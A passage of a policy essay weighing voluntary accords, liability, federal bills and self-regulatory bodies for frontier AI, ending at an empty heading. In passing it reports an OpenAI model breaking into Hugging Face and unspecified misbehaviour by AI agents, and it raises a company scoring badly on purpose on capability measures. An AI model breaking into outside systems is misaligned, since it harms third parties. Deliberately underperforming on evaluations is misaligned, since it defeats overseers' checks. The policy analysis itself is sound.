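Business customers have more specific demands. A bank that gives an AI agent access to its accounts wants evidence that the agent will behave, and it may choose the supplier with better audit results. AIUC, a startup that insures AI agents, has published an audit standard that it developed with input from AI companies and more than 250 Fortune 500 executives. An insurer can charge less to a company that passes such an audit and refuse to cover one that fails.

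Customers and their insurers, however, care most about harm to the customer, and many of the harms that worry governments fall on other people. When OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face, the harm did not depend on Hugging Face being a customer. Lawsuits cover part of this gap. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action over the breach, and that Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". But a company cannot pay out more than it owns, a limit Steven Shavell analysed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Voluntary incentives are therefore weakest for the largest disasters. If a company worth $1 trillion risks causing $10 trillion of damage, it stands to lose only a tenth of that amount, and so has too little reason to be careful.

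Companies may also comply because they fear what else the government could do to them. The Center for American Progress, where Baird is a fellow, calls the administration's testing framework "voluntary" in name only and argues that the president, without explicit authority from Congress, controls when companies may release powerful models. Londoño, from the other side of politics, raises a similar concern in *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (2026), warning that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits and puts protected speech at risk. Such pressure may well secure compliance, but companies that fear an official's displeasure will work to please that official, which may not make their models safer.

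### The regulatory threat

The prospect of legislation is a more orderly form of pressure. Kathleen Segerson and Thomas Miceli's *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998) models a polluter that can either agree to cut its pollution or risk a legislative mandate. For example, if there is a 0.5 chance of a mandate that would cost the polluter 100, its expected loss is 50, so it will spend up to 50 on voluntary measures that would prevent the mandate. If the chance falls to 0.1, it will spend no more than 10.

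In their model, the company and the regulator can always find an agreement that both prefer to waiting for the legislature, because voluntary measures achieve the same result at lower cost. How much the public gains depends partly on the strength of the threat and partly on who has the bargaining power. Suppose that full protection costs the company 60 through voluntary measures and 100 under a mandate, that cost rises in proportion to protection, and that the regulator cares only about protection. If the chance of a mandate is 0.5, the regulator can expect half of full protection by waiting, so it will accept any offer better than that. The company's expected cost from waiting is 50, so it will spend up to 50 on voluntary measures, which buys 50/60, or 83%, of full protection. The agreement will therefore provide between 50% and 83% of full protection.

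| Chance of a mandate | Most the company will spend | Protection if the company sets the terms | Protection if the government sets the terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 60 | 60% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 50 | 50% | 83% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 10% | 17% |
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

An agreement can therefore be better than hoping for a law and still be much worse than the law. Zuckerberg drafted the accord, so it probably lies towards the company's end of the range, although the officials who worked on the text may have moved it towards the other end.

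*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), by John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett, models the threat of legislation as coming from the public. Citizens can get a law passed, but organising a campaign takes time and money. Suppose the law is worth 80 to them and the campaign would cost 30, for a net gain of 50. If companies voluntarily provide protection worth slightly more than 50, the campaign is no longer worthwhile. The citizens are no worse off than if they had campaigned, and the companies avoid the stricter law. If the campaign would cost 60, the companies need to provide protection worth only slightly more than 20. The paper also reports that American companies cut toxic releases faster in states where more people belonged to conservation groups. This fits the model, though people in those states may also have been more inclined to buy from cleaner companies.

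Both models treat the industry roughly as a single company, but an industry with several companies has a free-rider problem. Suppose the 0.5 chance of a mandate falls to zero if all six companies carry out an agreement, and to 0.1 if only five do. The sixth company's expected loss from doing nothing is then 0.1 × 100 = 10. It will drop out if its share of the work costs more than 10, even though all six would be better off with the agreement at any cost below 50 each. Companies that never signed, such as Microsoft and Amazon, can benefit in the same way if the accord reduces the demand for legislation.

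### Ruling out legislation

A government therefore weakens voluntary effort when it rules out legislation. On the day of the accord, Trump promised not to support "guardrails" or other restrictions on AI, but the document he signed that day includes the sentence "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations." A company has more reason to meet the December dates if it expects legislation than if it expects Trump to keep his promise. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) concludes that the accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight behind it.

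The threat of a mandate also has to depend on what the companies do. If the chance of a mandate is 0.5 when they miss their dates and 0.1 when they meet them, meeting the dates is worth up to 40 to a company. If the chance is 0.5 either way, meeting them does nothing to prevent the mandate. A president who promised a law whatever the companies did would lose this influence too.

Some of the threat of regulation comes from the states. In the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the lead sponsors of three state laws called recent misbehaviour by AI agents "a warning shot to us all". Suppose a company sees a 0.1 chance of a costly federal mandate and, independently, a 0.4 chance of an equally costly one from the states. The chance of at least one is 1 − (0.9 × 0.6) = 0.46, so the company would spend up to 46% of the cost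 of a mandate to avoid both. If Congress overrode state laws and put nothing in their place, that figure would fall to 10%. The single statute that Londoño prefers would have this effect only if it imposed no substantial duties.

Supporters of a purely voluntary approach can reply that threats make companies secretive. The Force wants laboratories to warn it early of breaches, and a company may keep quiet if it expects its warning to be used as an argument for new rules. This objection is serious, but a government can largely answer it by promising not to penalise companies for what they promptly report. It can still threaten to legislate if companies miss their deadlines.

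## The case for enforceable rules

People who want a binding law doubt that companies' interests are close enough to the public's for promises to work. A company does not pay for most of the harm its model could do to outsiders, it may lose business to a less careful rival, and nobody can hold it to an accord it never signed. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* (2026), Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, writes that the aim is to ensure that AI laboratories make decisions in the public interest.

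### Harm to outsiders

Hugging Face had no say in how well OpenAI isolated the model that broke into it. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality, and a company that cares only about profit will ignore it. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million and would prevent $50 million of expected harm, only $5 million of it to the developer. Such a company would not spend $10 million to save itself $5 million, even though the safeguard would leave society $40 million better off.

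A law can correct this by requiring the safeguard or by making the developer pay for all the harm. If the developer is liable for the full $50 million, it has a reason to look for a safeguard itself, and the government doesn't need to know which one works. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Steven Shavell set out when lawsuits are enough. They work well if companies understand a risk better than regulators do, and badly if a company could not pay for the damage or could escape a suit. AI developers understand their models better than officials do. But a catastrophe could cost more than a developer owns, and the victims of a poisoning might never find out which model helped the poisoner. Liability therefore suits moderate, traceable harm, such as a break-in by an AI agent, much better than catastrophe.

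The government needs a way to act before a catastrophe happens. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, reported on a July bill that would authorise the government to shut down or restrict risky models.

For some dangers, the public is only as safe as the least careful developer makes it. If five companies train their models to refuse to help with a biological weapon and a sixth does not, anyone who wants that help will go to the sixth. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the White House accord, and a company founded next year won't have signed it either, but a law can cover them all. Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, makes this argument for independent monitors in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026). He wants legislation to require them inside every AI company, and adds that Congress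 left social media companies to regulate themselves and that this failed. A national law would still have gaps, because a foreign developer that publishes its model's weights for free may have nothing in the United States for a court to seize.

### Competition as a two-company game

Competition can make companies careless even when they would all prefer to be careful. Suppose two companies must each decide whether to test a model thoroughly or rush it out. The table gives one company's profit, in invented units, and its rival faces the same payoffs.

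| | Rival is careful | Rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 8 | 3 |
| Company is careless | 10 | 5 |

Carelessness raises the company's profit from 8 to 10 if the rival is careful, and from 3 to 5 if the rival is careless. The company gains 2 either way, so it will be careless whatever it expects its rival to do. The rival reasons the same way, and both end up with 5 when they could have had 8 if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

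Now suppose a law fines careless companies. A company will weigh the 2 it gains from carelessness against the expected penalty, which is the chance of detection multiplied by the fine. The law works only if the expected penalty is more than 2.

| Chance of detection | The fine must exceed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2 |
| 50% | 4 |
| 10% | 20 |
| 1% | 200 |
| 0% | No fine is large enough |

With a 10% chance of detection and a fine of 30, the expected penalty is 3. A careless company then earns 7 if its rival is careful and 2 if its rival is careless, less in each case than it would earn by being careful. Both companies are therefore careful, earn 8 each and pay no fines. If the fine is only 15, the expected penalty is 1.5 and both remain careless, so the law costs them money without improving safety, and if nobody checks, it has no effect at all.

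Companies may also have an innocent reason to ask for regulation. In the game, an effective law raises each company's profit from 5 to 8 because it restrains the rival as well. A request for rules therefore doesn't prove Stigler's suspicion that companies want them to exclude competitors, though the suspicion may still be right in a particular case.

But companies compete for years and can punish one another without a law. Suppose each stays careful until the other is careless, and then stays careless. A company that cheats gains 2 in the first round and loses 3 in every later one. Cheating leaves the company worse off overall if it values each round at more than 40% of the round before. This is the best reply to the competition argument, but it assumes that each company can see what the other is doing. Much carelessness in AI happens during training or internal use, where rivals can't see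 it, and the accord's audit reports go only to the company's board. A company that expects the next model to decide the race also has little reason to care about later rounds.

### Fines and detection in practice

The fines in recent bills look small compared with what a developer might gain by breaking the rules. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a bill with a minimum penalty of $1 million a day and says this is high enough to hurt even the largest companies, but that seems doubtful. A developer with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in about $55 million a day. If it breaks the rules for 30 days to release a model early, it risks a fine of $30 million. With a 10% chance of detection, the expected penalty is $3 million, and a month's lead over a rival could easily be worth more than that.

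The FRONTIER Act, a House bill on frontier models, proposed higher penalties for the worst cases. According to the Office of Congresswoman Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the July version, ordinary violations would cost up to $1 million per violation per day. Defying an emergency order would cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful defiance would be a crime.

A power to block a model's release has a stronger effect than most fines, because a company gains little from rushing a model it can't sell. Breaches are also easy to spot, since a public release is hard to hide. The power is much less effective for models that a company uses only internally, because only people inside the company can notice a breach.

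Congress can raise a fine by changing a number in the bill, but better detection takes staff and equipment. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this point about a proposed testing requirement, which would bind only to the extent that CAISI can keep up with new models. Third Way's *Check Before Launch*, which argues for mandatory vetting like that for cars, medicines and nuclear technology, puts CAISI's budget at $15 million and calls this too small for systematic assessment. ABC's figure was even lower. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* criticises the July bill on similar grounds, as its title indicates. A law that requires tests but doesn't fund the staff to run them falls close to the bottom row of the table.

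### Sunstein's regulatory commission

Sunstein (2026), in *The AI Regulatory Commission*, argues that a permanent AI regulator, like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, should be created now. Cass Sunstein is a Harvard law professor who, under President Obama, ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations. His commission could investigate companies, require regular reports, write rules, impose civil penalties and issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats. Courts could review its penalties and rules, and probably its emergency orders.

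The agency might also have to report on AI's dangers within 90 days of its creation. This partly answers people who want to study the dangers first, because the agency could then act on its findings without waiting for Congress. However, Congress would still have to decide on the agency's powers before reading the report.

Sunstein calls his 16 design notes preliminary and leaves several questions open, including whether the commission should license AI companies and whether fees from those companies should fund it. Fees would spare the commission a yearly fight over its budget. But with only a few developers paying, the commission might worry about losing one of them, so Congress would do better to set the fee by law than to let the commission negotiate it.

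He also suggests that the agency should generally have to consider costs and benefits when it makes rules. This is reasonable for ordinary harms but difficult for catastrophes. Suppose a rule costs $1 billion and the catastrophe it guards against would cost $1 trillion. The rule is worth having if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than 0.1 percentage points, but nobody can measure whether a safeguard lowers it by 0.05 points or 0.2. A duty to consider costs and benefits is much safer than a duty to prove that benefits exceed costs, which would let a company challenge almost any such rule in court.

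The hardest question is how to make the regulator independent of the president. Sunstein would prefer five members whom the president cannot remove at will, which would reduce political pressure. But he notes that the Supreme Court has recently rejected the idea of independent agencies, except for the Federal Reserve and possibly some others, and he thinks Congress probably lacks the power to create an independent AI commission. As a substitute, a president could publicly promise to dismiss members only for good cause, but the regulator's independence would then depend on a voluntary promise that nobody could enforce.

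### The three bills

According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Congress now has three serious frontier AI bills before it: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. All three would place a new regulator in the Commerce Department, where it would answer to the president. Notices carried by Targeted News Service date the SAFE AI Act's draft text to 2 December and the MONITOR Act's introduction to 3 December.

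The table follows Hashim and colleagues, who describe liability and start dates only for SAFE. Entries marked "July" come from the earlier version of FRONTIER, and the revision may have changed them.

| | SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs, Maloy) | MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Revised FRONTIER Act (Trahan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
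| Binding standards | Models must meet government safety standards | Each advanced model needs approval before release | No binding federal safety standards |
| Power to block release | The Commerce Secretary may block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous | The regulator may refuse approval | The government may block dangerous models |
| Liability | Developers are liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties | Not reported | July: fines of up to $1 million per violation per day |
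| State laws | Stronger state laws remain in force | Stronger state laws remain in force | Stronger state laws remain in force; the July version overrode some |
| Start dates | Emergency orders almost at once; most measures after 18 months | Not reported | July: 180 days for the regulator to write the main rules |

The bills differ most on who should test the models. FRONTIER and MONITOR would rely on private verification organisations. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* defends this choice, arguing that more money for CAISI would not be enough because the necessary tests do not exist yet. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* likewise favours drawing on the industry's specialists. The July version is mainly a management-based rule, because the verifiers would judge whether the largest developers' own safety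 plans were adequate.

But under that version the developer would hire its own verifier. There are only about five frontier laboratories, so a verifier that lost one client would lose much of its business, which gives it a strong reason to be lenient. The July version tried to limit this problem by requiring the government to license verifiers and Congress's audit office to report on their independence every year. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that, with so few laboratories, government-run assessment could be faster and more independent. SAFE's embedded evaluators therefore seem the better design if Congress pays for enough of them. If it doesn't, private verifiers are the better option.

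SAFE would also let CAISI go beyond testing and require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, or to limit the inputs to their development, and to keep a specified level of human oversight. In effect, according to Hashim and colleagues, CAISI could ban fully automated AI research, in which AI systems develop their successors without people. The competition argument applies especially well here, because a company that slowed its research alone would fall behind, while a common limit would slow its American rivals too. But a limit on capability growth needs an agreed measure of capability, and a company could try to score badly on whatever measure the regulator chose.

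Preemption of state laws was the main obstacle for FRONTIER's forerunner, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the head of one advocacy group said the draft turned a floor on state legislation into a federal ceiling. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought overriding state laws would make it do more harm than good.

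All three December bills let states go further. Jacobs describes SAFE as "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A weak federal law does less harm if it is only a floor, because states can add what Congress left out. But companies have less reason to support such a law, since they would still face different rules in different states.

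A separate Senate negotiation might bring preemption back. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were discussing a bill to override state AI laws. The bill would also require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophe, and let the government block unsafe models, subject to challenge in federal court.

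SAFE is the only one of the three December bills with sponsors from both parties, and its one Republican sponsor is Celeste Maloy of Utah. Support for emergency powers may be wider. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, reported that Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, supports a "kill switch" for models that go rogue. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in January.

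### Capture by incumbents

Large AI companies have helped shape the debate about regulating them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI once openly advocated licensing for powerful models. In October 2026 Anthropic was circulating a draft federal bill to lawmakers. According to a company spokesperson cited in New Vision's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (2026), the bill requires developers to test their most powerful models, publish the findings, submit the models to independent evaluation and maintain strong security. Hashim's *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026) argues that the draft is much weaker than FRONTIER and might even make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today.

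Capture can therefore make a law too strict for newcomers or too lenient for incumbents. Licensing risks being too strict for newcomers. If approval takes six months, a start-up may run out of money, while an established company can live on sales of its existing products. Like SB 53, the July version of FRONTIER spared smaller developers its heaviest duties. It required independent verification only of developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, so a challenger could grow quite large before it needed a verifier. This protects competition but sacrifices some safety, because a small company can also train a dangerous model.

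Exemptions don't help when a law is too lenient. Congress can address this by letting states add stricter rules and by publishing drafts early enough for outsiders to criticise them. Voluntary agreements are at least as likely to be too lenient, since companies can refuse to sign anything that would cost them much.

### Political misuse

A government that can block a model can also use that power against a company it dislikes. An official might delay a licence because a chatbot criticised the president, or demand a favour in return for approval. If the president can dismiss the regulator at will, as Sunstein expects, the regulator will find it hard to resist pressure from the president. This objection is serious whichever party governs.

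But Washington already exercises some of this power without a clear law. At the government's request, OpenAI initially released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners. The administration later cleared a broad launch, according to Axios reporting cited by the Center for American Progress. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) from Senator Gillibrand's office asked the administration which legal authorities it intended to use for such restrictions and which officials would decide. A company that doesn't know who made a decision, or under what law, will struggle to challenge it in court. A statute could make misuse harder by requiring written reasons, deadlines and court review.

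The July version of FRONTIER had most of these safeguards. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model only if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only by making a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Congress would receive every order. The bill also barred federal officials from using any other power to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, so it would have removed some discretion as well as adding some.

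MONITOR's licence is easier to misuse than an emergency order. To block a model under FRONTIER's July version, an official would have to make a finding and defend it. Under a licensing system, the official can block it by not deciding on the application. Hashim and colleagues observe that MONITOR would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. If Congress wants licensing, it could set a deadline after which a model counts as approved unless the regulator has given written reasons for refusing. That would protect companies from deliberate delay, but an understaffed regulator might run out of time and let a dangerous model through. Emergency orders avoid this problem, though the government has to notice the danger first.

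### Losing ground to China

The two-company game also explains why some people fear that regulation would help China. If the players are the United States and China instead of companies, no authority can fine them both. If American law makes its own developers careful while Chinese developers stay careless, the United States gets 3 and China gets 10. The bills' sponsors tend to deny that regulation conflicts with American leadership in AI. Representative Jay Obernolte, who led the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act with Lori Trahan, called the draft a step towards a framework which ensures that the United States "continues to lead the world in AI", in a statement quoted by Roll Call.

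His objection has little force against a short review before each release, because the delays do not add up from one model to the next. It has much more force against SAFE's power to limit growth. If American developers were six months ahead and a limit halved their pace for a year while China kept its pace, they would lose their entire lead.

Some duties could protect the American lead. FRONTIER's July version required large developers to publish how they secure their model weights against theft. A Chinese company that stole an American model would catch up at once, which would damage the American position far more than a month of testing would. The July version also covered any company in US interstate or foreign commerce that trained a large enough model, so a Chinese developer selling to Americans would have faced the same duties as its American competitors. Those duties would not have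 applied to models it sold only in China or supplied to the Chinese military.

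## The case for combining the instruments

Few people in this debate want only one instrument. Baird would have the government impose some duties before her commission reports, and the July version of the FRONTIER Act left the largest developers to write their own safety plans. People who argue openly for a combination think governments should decide which instrument comes first, what would prompt a move to the next, and which work companies should keep throughout. The best-known theory of this kind is in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by Ian Ayres, an American lawyer and economist, and John Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist who had studied managers and inspectors in nursing homes, coal mines and drug companies.

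### Persuasion first, punishment in reserve

When Ayres and Braithwaite wrote, most regulators believed in persuading companies, while most scholars of regulation believed in punishing them. Ayres and Braithwaite thought both were half right, because companies have mixed motives. Some managers obey a rule only when it is profitable, while others obey because it is the law or because they care about their patients or miners. The same manager may do both in the same month. Managers who care only about money will take advantage of a regulator who only persuades. A regulator who opens with threats insults conscientious managers, who then start to fight back, and spends money in court that could have paid for inspections.

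Chester Bowles, who helped run American price controls in the Second World War, estimated that roughly 20% of firms would obey any rule, 5% would try to evade it, and the other 75% would obey as long as the threat to the dishonest 5% was credible. If he was right, compliance would fall from 95% to something closer to 20% without a credible threat against those few firms.

Ayres and Braithwaite recommend a strategy called tit-for-tat, which the political scientist John Scholz had brought from game theory into the study of regulation:

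1. The regulator starts by cooperating. It explains the rule and gives the company time to comply.
2. While the company complies, the regulator goes on cooperating.
3. If the company cheats, the regulator promptly imposes a penalty, and a heavier one if the cheating continues.
4. Once the company repairs the fault, the regulator goes back to cooperating.

Suppose a safeguard costs a company $1 million a month. If the fine for omitting it is fixed at $500,000 a month, the company will keep paying the fine. If the fine starts at $500,000 and doubles every month, the company saves $500,000 in the first month, breaks even in the second and loses money from the third. Forgiveness also matters, because a company that would still be fined after installing the safeguard would have no reason to install it.

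### The enforcement pyramid

Ayres and Braithwaite draw the regulator's options as a pyramid. In their example, the regulator settles most cases by persuasion, which forms the wide base. The levels above it are, in ascending order, a warning letter, a civil fine, criminal prosecution, suspension of the company's licence and permanent loss of the licence.

A regulator needs the middle of the pyramid because it often cannot use a drastic sanction. No government will take a television station off the air over a minor breach, and the station knows it. The table uses invented numbers and assumes that the regulator detects every breach.

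| Breach | Gain to the company | Sanction | Chance the regulator would use it | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting an incident late | 5 | Ban costing 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 |
| Reporting an incident late | 5 | Fine of 20 | 50% | 10 |
| Releasing a model that failed its tests | 200 | Fine of 20 | 100% | 20 |
| Releasing a model that failed its tests | 200 | Ban costing 1,000 | 50% | 500 |

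The ban is 50 times as costly as the fine but does not deter the late report, and the fine does not deter the release. A regulator who wants to prevent both breaches needs both sanctions.

American federal policy on AI has little between persuasion and improvised regulation. The Super Intelligence Force can persuade companies, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports two occasions in the summer of 2026 when fears about cyberattacks led officials to improvise regulation of new models. But a company that merely skips a promised audit faces no federal fine.

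Ayres and Braithwaite add another pyramid for whole industries. It starts with self-regulation and moves up to rules that companies write and the state enforces, then to detailed government rules with discretionary punishment, and finally to automatic punishment. The government announces in advance that it will move up a level if the present arrangement fails. This regulatory threat gives companies a reason to discipline a competitor whose carelessness could bring stricter rules on all of them.

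The evidence for the theory is suggestive. In a study of 96 Australian agencies, Braithwaite and colleagues found a group that had enormous powers, such as closing a business or stopping an oil rig, but hardly ever used them and relied on quiet pressure instead. Ayres and Braithwaite admit that the data could not show whether the agencies achieved their goals. Braithwaite lists later studies in the theory's favour, including a 2016 review of corporate crime deterrence by Natalie Schell-Busey and colleagues, which found a significant effect in studies of several measures used together. The pyramid's popularity is weaker evidence, since Mascini (2013), in *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?*, suggests that practitioners like it partly because it endorses the professional autonomy they want.

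Tit-for-tat lets a company's first breach go unpunished, a weakness that matters a great deal for AI. That is tolerable when a nursing home is short of staff for a week, but a developer that publishes the weights of a dangerous model cannot undo the release. The strategy therefore suits procedural breaches, such as a late report or a missed audit, which happen often and do limited damage. For irreversible steps, the regulator must be able to use its most severe sanctions first.

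### Enforced self-regulation

Braithwaite had described the middle way between self-regulation and government rules ten years earlier, in *Enforced Self-Regulation*, and the 1992 book develops it. The legislature sets minimum standards, and each company writes its own rules to meet them. A government agency hears from public interest groups, then approves the rules or sends them back. A compliance group inside the company does most of the inspecting, while the agency audits the group and can prosecute breaches of the approved rules. If management overrules the head of compliance, the head must report this to the agency, and failing to do so is a crime.

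Insiders can check far more than officials can. At one Australian drug factory, three inspectors from the company's American headquarters came unannounced twice a year and stayed for over a week each time, or roughly 30 inspector-days a year. The government sent one inspector for one day a year, with advance notice.

American coal mining shows that a government can enforce rules it did not write. Mine operators may write their own roof-support plans, which a federal agency must approve. After a roof fall killed a miner at the Vanhoose Coal Company, a court sentenced a mine official to 60 days in prison for failing to follow the approved plan. It was the only such imprisonment that Ayres and Braithwaite knew of. Officials needed only a couple of days' work to approve most plans, and up to 30 days for an innovative one. There are so few frontier AI developers that approving their plans would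 take very little work even if every plan were innovative. The harder problem is that nobody understands how to keep an AI system under control nearly as well as engineers understand how to support a mine roof.

Enforced self-regulation is a management-based rule that also requires the agency's prior approval and a report whenever management overrules the compliance group. The accord's internal teams already look somewhat like compliance groups, but they answer to the company. A short law could require the head of each team to tell the government when management rejects a safety recommendation, which would change the team's position considerably.

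### Trust but verify

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* proposed "trust but verify", an approach that combines the instruments over time. Companies choose their safety practices and disclose them, public bodies check the disclosures, and legislators use the evidence to write better law. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". They want California to strengthen its system for evaluating models, make sure it hears about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

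California legislators had first attempted a stricter law. According to Lawfare, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required third-party audits and a shutdown mechanism, and then convened the experts whose report led to the lighter law.

Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek a fine from a large developer that breaks its own published framework, but no agency has to approve the framework first. In this respect the law resembles the American rules on oil spills that Ayres and Braithwaite describe. Oil companies wrote their own prevention plans, an engineer certified them, and the Environmental Protection Agency reviewed a plan only after a spill. A company that writes a vague plan faces little risk of a penalty under such a system, because a vague plan is hard to violate.

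The design therefore needs checking. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues this in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), quoting the California report's statement that "transparency alone is insufficient". The report's example was tobacco, where companies distorted public understanding despite the evidence. The group warns that without a strong requirement for third-party verification, the state may enforce SB 53 only in fairly egregious cases.

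The approach also needs a legislature that acts on what it learns. Otherwise, companies will keep publishing documents and the rules will not change. This is less likely when several states are running similar experiments. CSIS lists bills or laws built on published safety frameworks in California, New York, Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts.

### A FINRA for AI

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is the self-regulatory organisation for American stockbrokers. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) describes it as a private non-profit that writes and enforces rules, licenses brokers and is funded by its members' fees. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises it. Firms that deal with the public generally have to belong, so expulsion can put a firm out of business. Industry funding pays for wide inspection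 coverage. FINRA's predecessor inspected 45% of its members in 1968, while the SEC inspected only 5.5% of non-member dealers the following year.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an AI equivalent in July 2026 in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Industry would provide most of the money, and the board would include independent experts and people from open-source AI. At first, developers would voluntarily submit their most capable models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Less capable models would be exempt. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories.

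The idea won unusually broad support. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Satya Nadella endorsed it, that Sam Altman and Elon Musk called it thoughtful, and that David Sacks, who has generally opposed regulating technology, preferred it to direct government regulation. Hassabis wanted the body running before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). In October, Nguyen's article for the Council on Foreign Relations predicted that Jay Clayton, who oversaw FINRA when he chaired the SEC, would implicitly let the six accord companies set up such an organisation.

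In its final form, the body could keep a model off the American market, and the government could discipline the body. In the voluntary stage, the body could do little more than complain. Kahn notes that no federal agency except the SEC has clear legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and supervise them, so a body under any other department would probably need an act of Congress. Without one, any member could leave. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has asked for "a clear and precise roadmap" from the voluntary stage to the mandatory one. Hassabis's condition that the tests must first prove effective is reasonable, but he does not say who would judge this, and the voluntary stage could last indefinitely if the laboratories did.

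FINRA's record is also mixed. A former head of enforcement there said its fines were so low that some large brokerages found it cheaper to pay them than to comply. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", it labelled none. The consultancy SLCG, which advises lawyers in securities cases, counted at least 13 that deserved the label.

An AI body would face difficulties that FINRA does not. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy observe in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that no FINRA examination has ever produced a national security secret, while a body with early access to every leading model would be a prime target for spies. They recommend deciding in advance which findings to publish, which to give only to the laboratory and which to classify. Because models change and tests go out of date, they would have the body certify a company's processes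 and continuous monitoring instead of a single test result.

### Standards and auditors without an agency

In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, argues against creating a new regulator. He shares Sunstein's view that the Supreme Court has left little room for an AI agency independent of the president, and cites its June 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*. He thinks the laboratories already have many of the internal procedures they need, but lack a written standard and independent auditors to check each laboratory against it. Microsoft's internal reviewers of sensitive uses, for instance, have handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019 and once refused to allow real-time facial recognition on police body cameras. Gadinis writes that California registered inspectors in September, but that it is unclear what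 standard they are supposed to apply.

His model is accounting. In 1973 the profession's bodies founded the International Accounting Standards Committee, which remained a club for more than 25 years. The SEC then refused to recognise its rules unless it changed. In 2001 reformers separated the standard-setting board from the industry that funded it. Board members worked full-time, left their firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. In 2009 a group of public authorities, including the SEC and the European Commission, gained a veto over board appointments but no other power. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the standards. The arrangement would suit people who fear political misuse, since no president could rewrite the standard or dismiss the people who wrote it.

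An auditor can only refuse to give a company a clean report, so the refusal matters only if others attach consequences to it. In accounting they do, because securities law requires listed companies to file audited accounts. Pressure from an agency mattered too. In Gadinis's own history, the club reformed only when the SEC withheld something it wanted. AI developers face no obvious counterpart to this outside pressure. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who founded an institute to promote independent audits, told Fortune (2026) that "there's no one forcing them to work with third-party experts". The federal government could create such pressure by buying only from developers that pass an audit.

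The standard would also have to keep changing. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) says that standards often take 18 to 36 months from proposal to publication, far too long for AI. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024) argues that merely creating audit standards does harm, because it produces many inconsistent standards that people ignore. It proposes a permanent board to keep standards up to date.

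| Design | Who can punish whom | What happens without the backstop |
|---|---|---|
| Trust but verify | The state can fine a developer that breaks its own published framework | Companies publish vague frameworks, and nobody acts on the evidence |
| Supervised self-regulatory organisation | The body can bar a member's model from the market; the government can discipline the body | Members leave when a rule becomes expensive |
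| Independent standards and auditors | The auditor can refuse a clean report; customers, investors or a government must then act on it | A company can ignore a bad report or never commission one |

### Who pays the auditor

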